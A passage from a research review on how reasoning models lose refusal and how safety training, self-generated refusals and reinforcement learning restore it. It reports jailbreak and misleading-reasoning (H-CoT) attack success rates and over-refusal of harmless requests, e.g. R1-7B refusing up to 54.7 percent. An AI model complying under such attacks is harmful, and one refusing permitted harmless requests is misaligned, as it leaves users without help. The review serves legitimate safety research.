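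Zhang, Loye and colleagues trace much of that weakness to a pattern they call weak vacillation, in which a trace rejects the harmful core of a request but hesitates over its framing, such as a persona the user wants the model to adopt. In a smaller test on R1-7B, removing every other risky pattern from the data did not help, but removing weak vacillation as well cut the attack success rate from 45 to 21 percent. Training on a trace can therefore fill the supposed gap in safety coverage and still teach the model the wrong behavior.

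A weaker version of the missing-coverage explanation is still possible. Training R1-7B on refusals after an empty trace left it exactly as unsafe as before, at 63.3 percent, so what a model learns in a state it seldom visits may not carry over to the states it normally reaches. Short safety traces may work by teaching the model to decide quickly, which would keep it from reaching states deep in a long trace without making it safer in them.

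Qwen3-14B is the exception. With empty traces its harmful compliance fell from 60.0 to 1.3 percent, perhaps because Qwen3 already uses an empty trace when thinking is off. Its score on programming problems also fell, from 63.9 to 25.9 percent. The model may have started to skip its reasoning on other tasks.

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned models on their own refusals. It put a sentence before each harmful prompt saying that the prompt was harmful and that the model should refuse, then collected the model's traces and answers and used a safety classifier to remove the unsafe ones. The fine-tuning data left out the added sentence and also included the model's own responses to harmless prompts. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, harmful compliance fell from 38.2 to 9.6 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 52.3 to 27.1 percent for R1-8B.

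No outside teacher supplied these refusals, so the models could already produce them. But a model whose safety training didn't cover long traces may also be able to refuse and not do so after its ordinary traces. The method also gives the model practice at refusing after a trace, so it would work whether safety training had missed long traces or refusal had been trained away.

Removing the traces from the refusals used in training eliminated all of R1-7B's improvement. Leaving out the added sentence and keeping only prompts that Qwen3-8B answered safely five times out of five also produced no improvement. Training a model on prompts it already refuses seems to do nothing for the cases where it fails to refuse.

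### Repair through a reward

*Beyond SFT* compares SFT on STAR-1's written traces with reinforcement learning on the same prompts, where a reward model scores the model's own responses. On AttaQ, a safety benchmark that runs from 0 to 1, R1-7B's score rose from 0.37 to 0.76 with SFT and to 0.78 with reinforcement learning.

Repairing refusal with a reward does not prove that a reward caused the damage. R1-7B had no reinforcement learning of its own. Rewarding a model for safe answers after its own long traces also trains it in the states that a coverage gap leaves out, so the repair is consistent with missing coverage too. The experiment does show that a reward can change refusal substantially in a reasoning model, though the trained-away explanation requires a change in the opposite direction.

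Failed repairs are also hard to interpret. In the same study, SFT on SafeChain left R1-7B's score at 0.37 and lowered Qwen3-8B's from 0.73 to 0.49, even though SafeChain, like STAR-1, consists of long safety traces. STAR-1 raised the score of IBM's Granite-4.0-Tiny-Preview by only 0.02. A repair can fail because the data does not suit the model, whatever caused the model to stop refusing, so SafeChain's failure to help LIMO-32B is weaker evidence against a coverage gap than it first seemed.

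*Self-ReSET* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) trains models to recover in the middle of a trace. A second model reads each trace as it is generated and marks the first token where the trace becomes unsafe. The training program cuts the trace there, stores the beginning, and later has the model continue from it. The model gets a reward of 1 if it ends with a safe answer and 0 otherwise. On harmless prompts it gets the reward only if it helps, so refusing everything does not maximize its reward.

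The baseline used the same prompts and the same reinforcement learning algorithm, DAPO, a relative of GRPO, but always started at the beginning of the response. The table gives the percentage of safe responses from R1-7B. H-CoT is a set of attacks that give the model reasoning in which the harm is hard to spot.

| Test | Before | Ordinary start | Restarted from unsafe traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (plain requests) | 40.1 | 95.6 | 97.5 |
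| HarmBench (plain requests) | 23.4 | 86.1 | 85.1 |
| WildJailbreak (jailbreaks) | 48.1 | 70.5 | 91.3 |
| H-CoT (misleading reasoning) | 0.0 | 3.0 | 23.5 |

On plain requests, ordinary training worked as well as training from unsafe traces. Someone who tested only those requests would have concluded that ordinary training had repaired the model. But the model with ordinary training still failed 97 percent of the time when an attacker supplied the reasoning. A model can regain normal refusal on plain requests and still fail often deeper in the trace.

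Many of these results come from R1-7B and R1-8B. Both were trained from base models, so even a successful repair can't show that reasoning training removed refusal.

### Repairs that could separate the causes

A repair can help diagnose the cause if the explanations predict different results for it. The table lists four such repairs that researchers could try on a model whose safety-trained parent is available.

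| Repair | Coverage gap | Trained-away refusal | General drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the same number of safety examples early or deep in the trace | Only deep examples restore refusal deep in a trace | Both placements help | Both placements help |
| Reverse the pressure to answer, without safety data | Refusal stays low | Refusal returns along with abstention | Refusal stays low |
| Compare relearning speed with a model that never had safety training | About the same speed deep in a trace | Faster | Faster, if part of the behavior survived |
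| Resume the original reward after the repair | Refusal holds when the partial trace is fixed | Refusal falls again, and faster than under a neutral reward | Refusal falls again at the same rate under any reward |

Training examples that teach refusal early in a trace can succeed without filling a gap in safety coverage, because a model that refuses at once never reaches the states deep in the trace. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) reports that adjusting a model's activations during the first few reasoning steps removed most harmful compliance, and that continuing for longer added little. Researchers should therefore test each repaired model by having it continue the same long partial traces, written before the repair. To build examples that teach refusal deep in a trace, they can use the method proposed in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts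 Safety Alignment* (2026), which chooses the point in a response that most favors a harmful continuation and trains the model to refuse from there.

The two sets should contain the same refusals, and the training loss should count only the refusal tokens. Otherwise, the deep examples will change the weights more. Even with these controls, the test can't distinguish missing safety coverage from training that suppressed refusal only at the end of a trace, because deep examples would be the best repair in both cases.

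Switching to a neutral reward would stop training from lowering refusal further but would not restore it, so refusal could stay low even if the old reward caused the drop. Researchers need training that rewards declining some harmless problems, such as the mix with one unanswerable problem in ten that restored abstention in Shi and colleagues' runs. The penalty on harmful search activations that Yang and colleagues used is less suitable because they needed harmful requests to construct it.

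As in the justified-abstention arm, the model gets practice at declining after a long trace, which confounds the result. One way to avoid this is to train only on short traces and test refusal in long ones. If refusal returns in the long traces, practice at declining in them can't be the reason. If it doesn't, the researchers should check that abstention rose in long traces before they reject the trained-away explanation.

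**Relearning speed.** A fair comparison requires both models to have the same reasoning training and the same starting refusal rate. It also helps to use refusals written for each request, because with stock refusals the test would mostly measure how fast a model memorizes a string. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) found that a model learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an arbitrary fixed sentence, reaching near-perfect copies within roughly 100 steps.

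*SafeEvo* (2026) reports that base models, which have had no safety training, already contain working refusal circuits, meaning sets of components that together produce refusals. This would narrow the difference in relearning speed. The comparison can also be biased in the other direction, because a model with a pure coverage gap can still refuse at the start of a response and may quickly extend that skill to deeper states. Faster relearning is therefore weak evidence for a push, and it doesn't distinguish a push from drift at all.

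Resuming RLVR after restoring refusal comes closest to testing whether the reward itself trains refusal away, but only if a second copy of the repaired model resumes with a neutral reward, because repaired refusal can decay without any reward. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues gave Mistral-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on harmless data. Its rate of harmful responses rose from 23.9 to 86.5 percent when the safety training used fixed refusals, and from 10.5 to 70.1 percent when the refusals were written to fit each request. Without the second copy, a researcher who saw a similar rise after resuming RLVR could easily blame the reward for an effect that any further training would have had.

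The opposite mistake is also possible if the repair restores refusal but the model still never abstains on the training problems. The reward then has no abstentions to penalize, so refusal could hold steady even though the same reward weakened it the first time. The training set should include problems on which the repaired model sometimes abstains.

### What developers can do in the meantime

Some measures are reasonable under any of the explanations, and the easiest is to put a small number of safety traces into the reasoning data from the start. Yong and Bach's 50 examples caused no measurable loss in reasoning, but their tests used plain harmful requests and did not include harmless requests that look harmful. Zhang, Loye and colleagues, who included jailbreaks, found that 1,000 examples worked much better than 100.

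Safety data should also include harmless requests. R1-7B refused up to 54.7 percent of harmless test requests when Zhang, Loye and colleagues left out their 100 harmless examples, and at most 12 percent when they included them. Including them also raised the success rate of attacks from 1.3–2.0 percent to 4.0–7.3 percent.

When a model has already lost refusal, training it on its own refusals has fairly mild side effects. In Lee and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B's average reasoning score rose from 74.5 to 77.2 percent, and its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.8 to 2.8 percent. The repair was incomplete in R1-8B, which kept its reasoning score but still gave harmful answers to 26.5 percent of StrongReject requests. Training on STAR-1 lowered that to 3.5 percent, but reasoning fell by 3.2 points and refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.4 to 12 percent.

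Reinforcement learning with a safety reward seems to protect reasoning better than SFT on STAR-1. In *Beyond SFT*, R1-7B's score on a mathematics competition rose from 46.3 to 49.5 percent, though Qwen3-8B lost 1.2 points on graduate-level science questions. *Beyond SFT* did not test whether the models refused harmless requests. Self-ReSET did, and R1-7B helped with 96.4 percent of such requests after training, up from 91.2 percent before. The main drawback is computing time. For the small Qwen3-0.6B, Lee and colleagues needed 21.3 hours for GRPO and about 3 hours for their own method, including data generation.

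Published over-refusal rates don't reliably predict what another developer will see. After training on STAR-1, R1-7B refused 2.4 percent of harmless requests in tests by Lee and colleagues and 36.4 percent in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that it failed to help with 26.4 percent. The strength of the training probably explains part of the spread. Lee and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, and their STAR-1 model still gave harmful answers to 47.9 percent of StrongReject requests, while Zhang, Zhang and colleagues' model was safe on 98.1 percent.

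Developers should therefore measure harmful compliance and over-refusal on their own model, using long partial traces as well as plain prompts. They should repeat the tests after every round of training, since more training may undo the repair.
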